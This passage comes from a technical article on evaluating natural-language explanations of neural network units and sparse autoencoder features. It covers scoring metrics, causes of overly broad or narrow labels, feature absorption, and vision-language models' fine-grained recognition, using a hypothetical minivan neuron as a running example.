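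Correlation would work well on the full probing set, since it gives "vehicles" a score of only 0.22. But simulation is too slow for a full probing set, and a small random sample may contain no text that activates the neuron. The OpenAI team therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, which use some texts that activate the neuron strongly and some random ones. According to Paulo and colleagues, this sampling method became standard.

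Its effect on the minivan unit is large. In a sample of 25 of the images that activate the unit most and 25 random images from the set, all 25 top images are minivans, so they also fit "vehicles". The 25 random images include on average only 0.5 vehicles of any kind. In about six out of ten samples, they include no vehicle other than a minivan, so "vehicles" gets a correlation of 1, the same as "minivans". Averaged over many samples, the correlation for "vehicles" is about 0.98.

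The scores of 0.22 and 0.98 come from the same formula applied to different mixes of vehicles. In the full set, non-minivan vehicles outnumber minivans by 19 to 1, while in the sample minivans outnumber them by about 50 to 1. With so many top images in the sample, correlation measures something close to recall. EleutherAI makes the same point with its feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the explanation "stop" could mark the word in every context and still achieve a high correlation.

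A researcher can correct for the sampling by weighting each random image by the number of images it represents, and Oikarinen and colleagues say that a properly corrected correlation need not have this bias. But weighting can't account for station wagon images that were never sampled, so the random part of the sample would have to be much larger than 25 images.

OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and said only that these explanations accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read such explanations more strictly, as claims that a neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept (recall) and only on those texts (precision). By that standard, even the most confident explanations had high error rates. Oikarinen and colleagues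 think top-and-random sampling explains the gap between the high scores and these error rates.

### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features fire so rarely that predicting their activations mostly means predicting whether they fire at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. For their two main scores, they have a language model do this using the explanation.

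In *detection*, the judge reads whole texts. EleutherAI's first version used 50 texts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of the range of activations, and 20 random texts that do not. The judge received the explanation with five texts at a time and said which ones activate the feature. It didn't have to find the token responsible, so detection is less strict than simulation. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $125 by detection and $4,700 by simulation.

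*Fuzzing* tests an explanation on single tokens. The judge sees 70 texts that all activate the feature, each with some tokens marked. In 50 texts the marks are on tokens where the feature fires, and in the other 20 they are on randomly chosen tokens where it doesn't. The judge decides which texts are marked correctly. Paulo and colleagues suggest using fuzzing and detection together, because an explanation that names the right word but leaves out its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

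For the "stop" feature, fuzzing would miss that the label is too broad. Every text in the test contains "don't stop" or "won't stop", so a judge who knows only that the feature activates on "stop" can tell the right marks from the random ones. Detection could catch the error only if one of the 20 random texts mentioned a bus stop.

EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive texts so that their unequal numbers don't matter. The minivan unit shows how little a random selection of inactive inputs reveals:

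- With equal numbers of active images and random inactive ones, the judge gets every minivan right and about 98 per cent of the rest. "Vehicles" has an expected balanced accuracy of about 0.99.
- With inactive images only from other vehicles, the judge still gets every minivan right, but wrongly accepts every sports car and fire engine. The balanced accuracy of "vehicles" is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

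"Minivans" scores 1 in both cases. Changing only the inactive images moves the score of "vehicles" from nearly perfect to worthless. About two in three samples of 20 random inactive images, as used in EleutherAI's detection test, would contain no vehicle.

EleutherAI acknowledges in its post that its scores favour recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It also tried hard negatives, which are counterexamples drawn from similar features. The average of its detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, which supports the cheaper method only as far as simulation can be trusted.

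Paulo and colleagues added other scores. *Surprisal* scoring checks whether the explanation helps a language model predict an activating text better than a fixed dummy explanation does. *Embedding* scoring uses the explanation as a search query and checks whether activating texts rank above the others. Both scores are reported as an AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one. For the minivan unit on the full image set, "vehicles" would have an AUC of 0.99, because only 2 per cent of the inactive images could score as high as a minivan.

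### Pictures made from the explanation

The opposite approach starts from the label and asks whether things that fit it make the unit fire. Kopf and colleagues' method, CoSy, does this for image models in three steps:

1. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the explanation, 50 in their example plots.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset on which it was trained. CoSy records the unit's activation on each.
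3. A formula compares the two groups of activations.

Kopf and colleagues use two formulas. One is again an AUC, this time the share of all pairs of a generated and a control picture in which the generated picture activates the unit more. The other is the *mean activation difference* (MAD):

MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on control pictures) / standard deviation on control pictures

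No human has to collect photographs for each new label, and a label can be any phrase the generator can turn into images. But a generator can't draw abstract labels such as "white areas" well. Kopf and colleagues think this is one reason that MILAN, which produces such labels, got an average AUC of 0.61 on a late layer of the classifier ResNet-18, against 0.93 for CLIP-Dissect.

If the four-van unit is labeled "minivans", the generator draws minivans, the unit fires on all of them, and the score is as high as it can be. If the unit gives 1 for every van and 0 for everything else, this label gets an AUC of 0.996. A label that named all four classes would get the same AUC and MAD. CoSy doesn't test the label on the other 150 vans. They are in the control set, where they count as ordinary pictures that happen to activate the unit.

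Oikarinen and colleagues explain why it is hard to detect a label that is too narrow when the test pictures are generated from it. The generated pictures are known to fit the label, but nobody has judged the control pictures, and some of them fit it too. The concept vector, which records which pictures fit, is therefore incomplete. A metric sensitive to these gaps would give correct explanations lower scores, so methods of this kind use metrics that aren't sensitive to them, and those metrics can't detect a label that is too narrow.

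A label that is too broad can lose little AUC if the unit responds even weakly to most of its pictures, because AUC depends only on the order of activations. Real units are rarely silent on similar categories. Suppose the minivan unit gives 10 for a minivan, 1 for any other vehicle and 0 for everything else, and 5 per cent of the generator's pictures for "vehicles" show minivans, the same share as among the dataset's vehicles. Even a sports car then activates the unit more than the 98 per cent of control pictures that contain no vehicle, so "vehicles" gets an AUC of 0.98, against 0.999 for "minivans".

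MAD does separate the labels in this example, since it is about 4 for "vehicles" and 29 for "minivans". But someone who saw only the score for "vehicles" might still find it good enough, because CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.85 on the same ResNet-18 layer.

CoSy's own reliability check doesn't cover such cases. Kopf and colleagues took 50 output neurons, whose classes are known, and compared the score of the true class with that of a randomly chosen one. For ResNet-18, the average AUC was 0.98 for true labels and 0.47 for random ones. A random class is usually something unrelated, such as a submarine or a coffee mug, so the check shows only that CoSy rejects completely wrong labels.

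Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to evaluate LINE. For any one unit, the control average and the standard deviation are fixed, so MAD ranks labels by the unit's average activation on generated pictures, which LINE's search is also designed to increase. A high MAD therefore shows little more than that the search worked.

Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA with generated images, including some harder comparisons. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model wrote 14 image prompts for each of three explanations of a unit (from MAIA, from MILAN and from a person), half meant to activate the unit and half unrelated. For each explanation, another copy of the model then picked the seven prompts out of all 42 that should activate the unit most and the seven that should activate it least. If MILAN said "vehicles" and the person said "minivans", the pool would contain pickups and buses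 as well as minivans. The model might then pick the buses for "vehicles", which would lower the average activation. The difficulty of the test depends on how much the three explanations differ.

Each approach can catch errors that the other misses, so the two can be combined. Huang and colleagues measured precision on newly generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combined the two into an F1 score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a similar combination for image models, in which people judge the top images and a generator produces images to test precision.

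### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They took units with a correct label and damaged the label in two ways. In the *missing-labels test*, they changed a random half of the ones in **c** to zeros to imitate an overly narrow explanation. In the *extra-labels test*, they changed random zeros to ones until there were twice as many ones, to imitate an overly broad explanation. A good metric should give the damaged label a lower score. They measured the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

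They ran both tests on eight sets of units from image and language models, including final-layer neurons and hidden units, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if the score fell for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of both tests. Five of the 18 metrics passed (correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU), and two more were borderline. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff on the judge's confidence changes.

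The table gives the results on real units. The last column comes from a separate comparison on units with known concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and checked how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect metric gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. The figures are averages over ten set-ups.

| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Ranking of known labels |
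|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUC, explanation as prediction | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| AUC, unit as prediction (CoSy) | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
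| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |

Recall gets 0 per cent on extra labels because it cannot fall when a label becomes broader. Correlation has the best ranking, but with 25 top and 25 random inputs it falls slightly below recall.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. In the simulation, every metric except recall detected extra labels when the unit fired on at least a tenth of the inputs. At 0.1 per cent, the frequency of one ImageNet class, doubling the labels lowered F1 by 0.33 and correlation by 0.15, but balanced accuracy by only 0.0005 and top-and-random correlation by 0.0002. Results on real images fit this pattern, with more metrics passing on a set of bird photographs in which each concept appears in at least 5 per cent of the images. Fine-grained units and SAE features fire rarely, so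 the choice of metric matters most for them.

Random extra labels only crudely imitate a broader category, since they add umbrellas and bananas to minivans instead of station wagons. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real categories. For each of the 1,000 class neurons of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, they replaced the class with the smallest broader category in WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet. Correlation fell for 99.6 per cent of neurons, top-and-random correlation for 70 per cent and recall for none. They call the results essentially identical to those with random labels. The same metrics pass, but some percentages changed a lot. Balanced accuracy went from 0 to 65 per cent, probably because a real category is often much more than twice the size of the class.

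The ranking test shows the same thing more practically, because recall's weakness appeared only when the wrong candidates included broader categories. When the candidates for ViT-B/16 were only the 1,000 class names, almost any metric could identify the right one, and recall scored 0.999. The wrong candidates for the minivan neuron were mostly names like "bookcase", which fit none of its top images. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, both as units and as candidate labels. Recall fell to 0.083 and top-and-random correlation to 0.437, while F1 still scored 0.876 and correlation 0.940.

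Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Cosine similarity passes both, yet when they added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept units, its ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric changed. Any drop in score larger than 0.001 also counts the same in these tests. The tests use correct labels for the whole probing set, which are never available when evaluating an unknown unit. In the ranking test with broader categories, correlation fell from 0.940 to 0.703 when an image-text model supplied the labels.

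## Why do explanations of such neurons come out too broad or too narrow?

Lenient scoring accounts for why the label "vehicles" passes, but not for why an explainer produced it for the minivan unit. Some causes lie in the examples the explainer receives and the words it can use, and a better explainer can remove these. It can't remove the causes that lie in the unit itself, whose behaviour may not match any short phrase.

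### Examples without counterexamples

Fifteen photographs of minivans fit the labels "minivans", "family cars" and "vehicles". If every minivan is parked at the kerb, the photographs also fit "parked cars on a street". La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) give a similar example in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, where it is hard to tell from a neuron's top images whether it recognises planes or only planes in the sky.

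Children face this problem when they learn words, and Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, worked out when examples alone can solve it. Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all these meanings remain possible, but "dogs" now seems unlikely, because four randomly chosen dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians. In the model, the probability of a meaning *h* after *n* examples *X* that all fit it is

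p(*h* | *X*) ∝ p(*h*) × (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ

Here p(*h*) is how plausible the meaning was before any examples, and size(*h*) is the number of things it covers. The chance of drawing any particular example at random from the category is 1 / size(*h*), so each further example makes larger categories less likely relative to smaller ones.

The imagined set of 50,000 images contains 50 minivans and 1,000 vehicles, so a given minivan photograph is 20 times as likely to turn up in a random draw from the minivans as in one from all the vehicles. Suppose the explainer starts by treating "vehicles" as 100 times as plausible as "minivans". After one minivan photograph, the odds still favor "vehicles" by 5 to 1. After two, they favor "minivans" by 4 to 1, after three by 80 to 1, and after fifteen by about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1. An explainer that reasoned this way should therefore not write "vehicles" after seeing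 fifteen minivans.

But top-activating examples are chosen for their high activations, not drawn at random from everything that fires the unit. Imagine another unit that gives 10 for a minivan and 6 for any other vehicle. Its top 15 images are all minivans too, although it fires on every vehicle in the set. Since both units are certain to produce 15 minivans, the images can't distinguish them, and the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of "vehicles" however many of the 50 minivans the explainer receives.

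People seem to take the source of examples into account. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment in which children learned a made-up word, "fep", for simple computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed out three very similar objects as feps, and the children applied the word only to objects of that narrow kind. In the other, the experimenter named one fep and offered a sticker to any child who could find two more, and the children picked objects that looked like the first. These children ended up with essentially the same three examples but applied the word to the broader category, as did adults. The children's own choices gave little evidence of where the category ended, and a ranking by activation has a similar weakness.

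These experiments don't show how a language model weighs examples, and even people don't always narrow a label as the formula suggests. MILAN's annotators, who often wrote generic descriptions, may have preferred familiar, mid-sized categories, such as "dog" over "Dalmatian" or "animal". Psychologists have proposed that children have such a preference, though Xu and Tenenbaum call this controversial.

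The formula can also favour a label that is too narrow. If 80 per cent of minivan photographs show a parked one, there is a 3.5 per cent chance that 15 random ones all do. When that happens, the formula favours "parked minivans" over "minivans" by a factor of 1.25¹⁵, or about 28. Photographs can also match in many other ways, such as weather, background and camera angle. If there are twenty unrelated details, each present in 80 per cent of minivan photographs, the chance that all 15 photographs share at least one is about half. Only the explainer's prior expectations count against such a label. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner considered every possible set of objects equally plausible, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples.

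Hard negatives work much faster, because in the model a single example that is not a fep gives every meaning that includes it a probability of zero. They have to be well chosen, though. A station wagon used as a negative would rule out "vehicles", but it would rule out "parked cars on a street" only if it were parked on a street. Because the problem lies in the examples, better ones could fix it. Some methods that supply them appear later, under remedies.

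### Missing words

If a method chooses its explanation from a fixed list of words and the right word is missing, it returns the best-scoring word on the list. Whether that word is too broad or too narrow depends on which words the list contains.

Suppose a method scores labels by intersection over union, and its list contains "car" and "vehicle" but not "minivan". In the same set of 50,000 images, the minivan unit fires on 50, and the ten classes of car contain 500. "Car" scores 50 / 500 = 0.1 and "vehicle" scores 50 / 1,000 = 0.05, so the unit gets the label "car", which is too broad. The unit that fires on four classes of van can get a label that is too narrow. If the list offers only "minivan" and "vehicle", "minivan" scores 50 / 200 = 0.25 and "vehicle" scores 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. The unit gets the label "minivan", which leaves out three quarters of the images on which it fires.

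Longer lists help, but they have gaps too. A list of single words, such as CLIP-Dissect's, can't contain "station wagon" or "sports car".

La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels their method returns depend on the collection of annotated images it uses. They ran *Network Dissection* with two collections, ADE20K and Pascal. With ADE20K, most of the labels it gave to units in the classifier ResNet18 were scenes, meaning concepts that cover a whole picture. Pascal has only colours, objects and parts, so no unit could get a scene label from it. The best single concept was a poor match, with an average intersection over union of 0.05 on either collection. Formulas of three concepts raised this to 0.08 on ADE20K and 0.09 on Pascal. Missing concepts are probably only part of the reason for these low scores, because an irregular unit would score low even with a perfect vocabulary.

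### Details lost in captions

Free-text labels aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but methods such as Describe-and-Dissect write them by summarising image captions instead of the images themselves, so the labels can't include details that the captions leave out.

The summary can lose details even when some captions are precise. Suppose that five of the 15 captions mention a minivan, four a van and six a car. The task is to say what the captions have in common, and the best common term is "vehicles", because most of the captions don't mention a minivan.

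This argument is based on how such methods are designed and doesn't establish how often the error occurs. Fixing the error requires a better explainer, such as a model that receives the images directly and can tell minivans from station wagons.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

Many methods show the explainer where in the image the neuron fired. The highlighted region can be misleading in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. By a late layer, the numbers stored for one patch may depend mostly on the contents of another patch.

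Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this with SAE features in CLIP's image encoder. One feature, which they call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor in the background of a picture. They traced that activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. An explainer given only the highlighted patch might have labeled the feature "floors".

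To check their tracing method, they started from a blank image and put back patches of the original image one at a time. The feature's activation recovered much faster when they began with the patches the tracing had picked out than when they began with the patches where the feature fired most.

A unit for minivans could behave the same way. If its strongest activation fell on the road in front of the car, a masked image would show asphalt, and the label might be "roads", which is both too broad and too narrow. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features at each layer by hand and found few such mismatches before layer 9 and a peak of about 14 per cent at layer 22. These judgments are subjective, as they admit, but the count suggests that the highlighted region is a fair guide for most features. The error comes from the masked image rather than the unit, and tracing corrects it but requires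 extra computation for every feature.

### Strong and weak activations

Suppose a unit gives 10 for minivans, 5 for moving vans and police vans, and 0 for everything else. With a cutoff of 8, "minivans" is exactly right, but with a cutoff of 3, it covers only a third of the images that activate the unit, and "vans" is a better label. A method that describes only the strongest activations leaves out the unit's weaker response to the other vans.

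La Rosa and colleagues avoid this choice by labelling several ranges of activation separately. Their method, *Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extends Mu and Andreas's search for logical formulas:

1. It collects all the unit's activations above zero and sorts them into five groups of similar values with a standard clustering algorithm.
2. It takes the lowest and highest value in each group as the limits of a range.
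3. For each range, it looks for the formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps the areas where the unit's activation falls within that range.

If the collection included suitable words, the unit above could get "minivan" for its highest range and "van AND NOT minivan" for a lower one. The original search took about an hour per unit for a single range, which would have made five ranges impractical. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes by estimating in advance which formulas couldn't be the best match.

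In many units, the labels became more specific as the activation rose. One neuron responded to streets in every activation range, but in more specific settings at higher ranges. The method described the weakest activations with formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover almost every image. It gave the same sort of label to untrained networks, so these labels probably mean that the unit isn't responding to anything in particular. In ResNet18, 93 per cent of the 128 units inspected had such a label in the lowest range and 37 per cent in the second lowest, but almost none had one above that. A label for the top range alone therefore leaves out two or three lower ranges in which the unit seems to respond to something specific.

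Those ranges contribute to a unit's effect on the network. When Oikarinen and Weng set the units of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time, the 10 per cent of images that activated a unit most accounted for only 31 per cent of its total effect on average, and the top half accounted for 77 per cent. One unit responded to different types of birds at different strengths, so the name of the type that activated it most would be too narrow an explanation.

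### Several kinds of input in one unit

One reported neuron activates most strongly on images of peacocks and vans. Another responds to rolls of toilet paper and the faces of one breed of dog. An explainer that looks for what the first neuron's top images have in common will find little beyond something like "objects outdoors", which is much too broad. If it describes only the more common kind, it might write "vans", which is too narrow. And if the neuron fires slightly more on peacocks, there may be no vans among the top 15 images.

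Researchers can separate the kinds of images that activate a neuron by grouping the images according to how the network represents them. This gives two clean groups for the peacock-and-van neuron. The number of groups depends on how similar the images in a group have to be. For a neuron that fires on apples and on sports scenes, a wide range of similarity thresholds gave two groups, while stricter thresholds gave three or more. A strict threshold might split the vans into minivans and delivery vans even if the neuron responds to both in the same way. Grouping can show that vans and peacocks need separate labels, but the label for the vans can still be too broad or too narrow.

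Polysemy may be more common than Mu and Andreas's figure of 31 per cent suggests, since they looked only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels for all five activation ranges were related, a judgment they call subjective, and got a figure of about 85 per cent. Oikarinen and Weng found a clear case in ResNet-50, where one unit responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

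One cause is that the neuron itself may respond to unrelated kinds of things. A better explainer could correctly write "peacocks or vans", but as the number of kinds grows, the explanation turns into a list.

### Distinctions without a common name

Networks don't have to group things the way English words do. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an image classifier that told 70 families of aircraft apart with 92 per cent accuracy, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on one of its last layers. One feature responded to fuselage windows on business jets and another to fuselage windows on airliners. "Fuselage windows" would be too broad an explanation for either, but a slightly longer phrase describes each well.

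Other features are harder to name. One fired mainly on the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and sometimes on the area around its engines. Another fired on the rear landing gear strut of the Dash 8, a propeller aircraft, and on various parts of its fuselage and the areas near its engines. For the first feature, "landing gear" would be too broad because it covers the landing gear of every other aircraft, and too narrow because it leaves out the engines. "Boeing 737" would also be too broad, since the feature may not respond to some parts of the aircraft. A correct explanation would need a whole sentence, which an explainer that aims for a short, familiar phrase won't produce.

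These descriptions are tentative. Sharma labelled the features by eye, in work that began as a bachelor's project, and based each label on the 50 image patches that activated the feature most, out of about 49,000 in the test images. The label "exclusively B737" therefore describes only the top 0.1% of patches for that feature. The classifier also divides each image into a seven-by-seven grid, which makes it hard to tell exactly which part of the aircraft a feature responds to.

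When a pattern has no common name, a better explainer can't supply one, but it could help by writing more or by using technical terms. For example, the main pattern in another of the features was "flap track fairings", the casings under a wing.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

SAE features have two further problems that come from how researchers train the autoencoder. The first is *feature splitting*, where one feature in a small autoencoder corresponds to several finer ones in a larger autoencoder. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A is for Absorption* with a mathematics feature that splits into algebra, geometry and so on. They also found a real case in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L".

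They don't consider such splits a serious problem, because the resulting features are still easy to identify. But splitting produces narrower features. If a vehicle feature splits into features for minivans, pickups and buses, the label "vehicles" still fits the top examples of all three but is too broad for each feature.

Some splits don't follow any natural boundary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained to reconstruct points on a circle. They could slightly lower their training loss by using more features, each firing on a smaller part of the circle. If a network represented how tall and boxy a vehicle is as a continuous quantity, an autoencoder might divide that quantity in the same way. One feature might fire on most minivans and some tall station wagons, so "minivans" would be only a roughly correct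 explanation.

*Absorption* leaves exceptions in a feature that otherwise looks simple. It can happen when one concept implies another, as "minivan" implies "vehicle". Ideally, both features would fire on a minivan. But training penalises the autoencoder for activations, often in proportion to their sum, so using one feature can incur a smaller penalty than using two.

Suppose the network represents a minivan as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "vehicle" and one for "minivan". If every feature's decoder direction also has length 1, two separate features need an activation of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single feature that points diagonally between the two directions produces the same sum with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Since minivans are always vehicles, including the vehicle direction in the minivan feature never causes a mistake. The general vehicle feature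 then has to be inactive on minivans, or the autoencoder would add the vehicle direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four independent concepts perfectly. When they changed the data so that one concept appeared only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present.

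The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A different feature fired on "short" and carried part of the "starts with S" direction. Its alignment with that direction was only about a fifth as strong as the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much. Removing this feature greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of it outside the "starts with S" direction made no significant difference.

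The label "starts with S" is therefore too broad, because it covers "short", an exception that the top-activating examples don't show. If a vehicle feature had the same problem, its top examples would be trucks, buses and sports cars, and nothing in them would lead an explainer to write "vehicles except minivans".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that use fewer features at a time. Larger autoencoders produce finer features, but those features also tend to have more exceptions. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also relies on removing features, which stops working in the model's later layers.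 *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later measure that avoids this by calculating each feature's contribution directly. *A is for Absorption* tested only the first letters of words in language models, so absorption between vehicle features in an image network is a prediction from the theory.

An explainer that received the missing cases could add exceptions to its label. But the exceptions look arbitrary, and a general feature may have many of them, so a complete explanation could be too long to be useful. Chanin and colleagues tried changing the size of the autoencoder and the number of features it uses at a time, but neither solved the problem. They suggest looking for a different way to train autoencoders.

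## Can the models and people involved tell similar classes apart?

Better examples won't help an explainer that can't tell a minivan from a station wagon. If a unit responds only to minivans, the explainer would treat a station wagon, included as a hard negative, as another minivan with an unexplained low activation. A judge with the same weakness would mark the correct label "minivans" as wrong, because it would mistake station wagons for minivans that fail to activate the unit.

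Most tests of fine-grained recognition use bird species, aircraft types or individual car models. Two car models are usually harder to tell apart than a minivan and a station wagon, so low scores on these tests probably exaggerate the problem for the minivan unit. They better reflect the difficulty for a unit that responds to a single type of aircraft.

### Vision-language models

A *vision-language model* is a language model connected to a *vision encoder*, a network that turns an image into numbers. GPT-4V, the model behind MAIA, is one. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten such models with CLIP and a similar encoder, EVA-G, at classifying images. The vision-language models had to say what was in each picture, either without any options (the open version) or with all the class names listed in the prompt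 (the closed version). An answer counted as correct if it contained the name of the right class.

| Model | Car models, open | Car models, from a list | ImageNet, open | ImageNet, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.1% | 58.2% | 48.5% | 60.6% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.1% | 66.6% | 39.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIP-L | not possible | 77.5% | not possible | 74.8% |
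| EVA-G | not possible | 90.2% | not possible | 79.2% |

The car pictures come from Stanford Cars, a dataset with 196 classes. Its class names include the year, so an answer with the right make and model but no year would count as wrong, which partly explains the scores near zero. The ImageNet scores are more relevant here because minivans and station wagons are both ImageNet classes. Strict scoring lowers these scores too, but answering "van" for a minivan is the same kind of error that makes an explanation too broad.

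The models often contained the information needed to identify a class even when their answers were wrong. LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that uses CLIP-L as its encoder, named none of the cars correctly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers in LLaVA's last layer, it identified 83 per cent of them. They attributed the failure mainly to training data, because models did better on classes that had appeared more often in training. After fine-tuning on labelled car pictures, LLaVA named about 90 per cent correctly, close to the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on CLIP-L's output.

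These models are old now. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced FG-BMK, a much larger test with 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. Many of the questions are multiple-choice or yes/no, and the wrong answers come from similar classes where possible. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended the test to newer models in a paper with the same title.

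InternVL3, an open model, got 99.8 per cent right when it only had to tell birds from other classes of animal. It got 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions right when the options were birds of different genera. With species from the same genus, such as two kinds of albatross, it got 61 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 62 per cent on yes/no questions, where random guessing would get 50 per cent.

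Accuracy varies a lot by subject. Another open model, Qwen2.5-VL, chose the right aircraft type 95 per cent of the time and the right dog breed 97 per cent, but the right bird species only 74 per cent. Accuracy also varies within a subject. On yes/no questions, LLaVA's ranged from nearly 90 per cent for some kinds of bird to about 30 per cent for others, and training on equal numbers of each kind largely removed the differences. A model's average accuracy on cars therefore wouldn't show how well it recognises minivans.

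The similarity of the options matters more than their number. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, gave 15 open models five options per picture: the correct class and the four wrong classes that a version of CLIP rated closest to the image. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, CLIP got 75 per cent right when choosing among all 102 and only 78 per cent with the five options, so nearly all its errors were confusions with a few similar kinds.

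Ghosh and colleagues also found that a model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it recognises fine-grained categories. CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT both scored about 48 per cent on general tests of answering questions about images, but on fine-grained tests CogVLM scored 77 per cent and LLaVA-NeXT 58 per cent. Anyone choosing an explainer would need to test it on the kind of distinction it will have to describe.

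Naming a class without options is still much harder than choosing it from a list. *Fine-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to name fine-grained classes, reports that LLaVA-OneVision-7B named 21 per cent of car models correctly and Idefics2-8B named 18 per cent, while both scored below 8 per cent on aircraft. The 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task named 79 per cent of the cars in categories it had seen in training. A smaller version fell from 71 per cent on those categories to 46 per cent on unseen ones, so the skill only partly carries over.

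Larger commercial models also have trouble with this. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs of 3,442 bird species and asked them to name the species without a list of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.7 per cent right and GPT-5 got 10.4 per cent. They did better on the genus, at 53 and 46 per cent. Many of the species are obscure, and few people could name them. Still, an explainer that can identify the genus but not the species would tend to produce labels that are too broad or that name the wrong species.

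Some photographs don't show enough to tell similar classes apart, like the minivan photographed so close that its roof is out of the frame. A good judge would decline to answer. Lawrence and colleagues included more than 3,000 such pictures of birds, and the models were bad at recognising that these showed too little. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could raise the share of pictures on which a model declined to answer from 3 to 23 per cent.

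The newest commercial models in FG-BMK are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues plot both models' accuracy on bird species without giving the numbers, and report that it falls as the classes get finer, as it does for every other model. On questions about details of a bird's appearance, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86 per cent right on bill length and 61 per cent on colours, but only 47 per cent on shapes, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. A minivan differs from a station wagon mostly in shape, although a car's outline may be easier to judge than a bird's tail. No comparable test of the strongest models released since then has turned up.

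A suggestion in the prompt can make a model worse at telling similar classes apart. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint about the species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes/no questions about birds fell from 71 to 29 per cent, well below chance. On multiple-choice questions it fell only from 74 to 63 per cent. A judge deciding whether a picture fits the label "minivans" is answering a yes/no question. An agent that already has a hypothesis has, in effect, added a hint to its own prompt.

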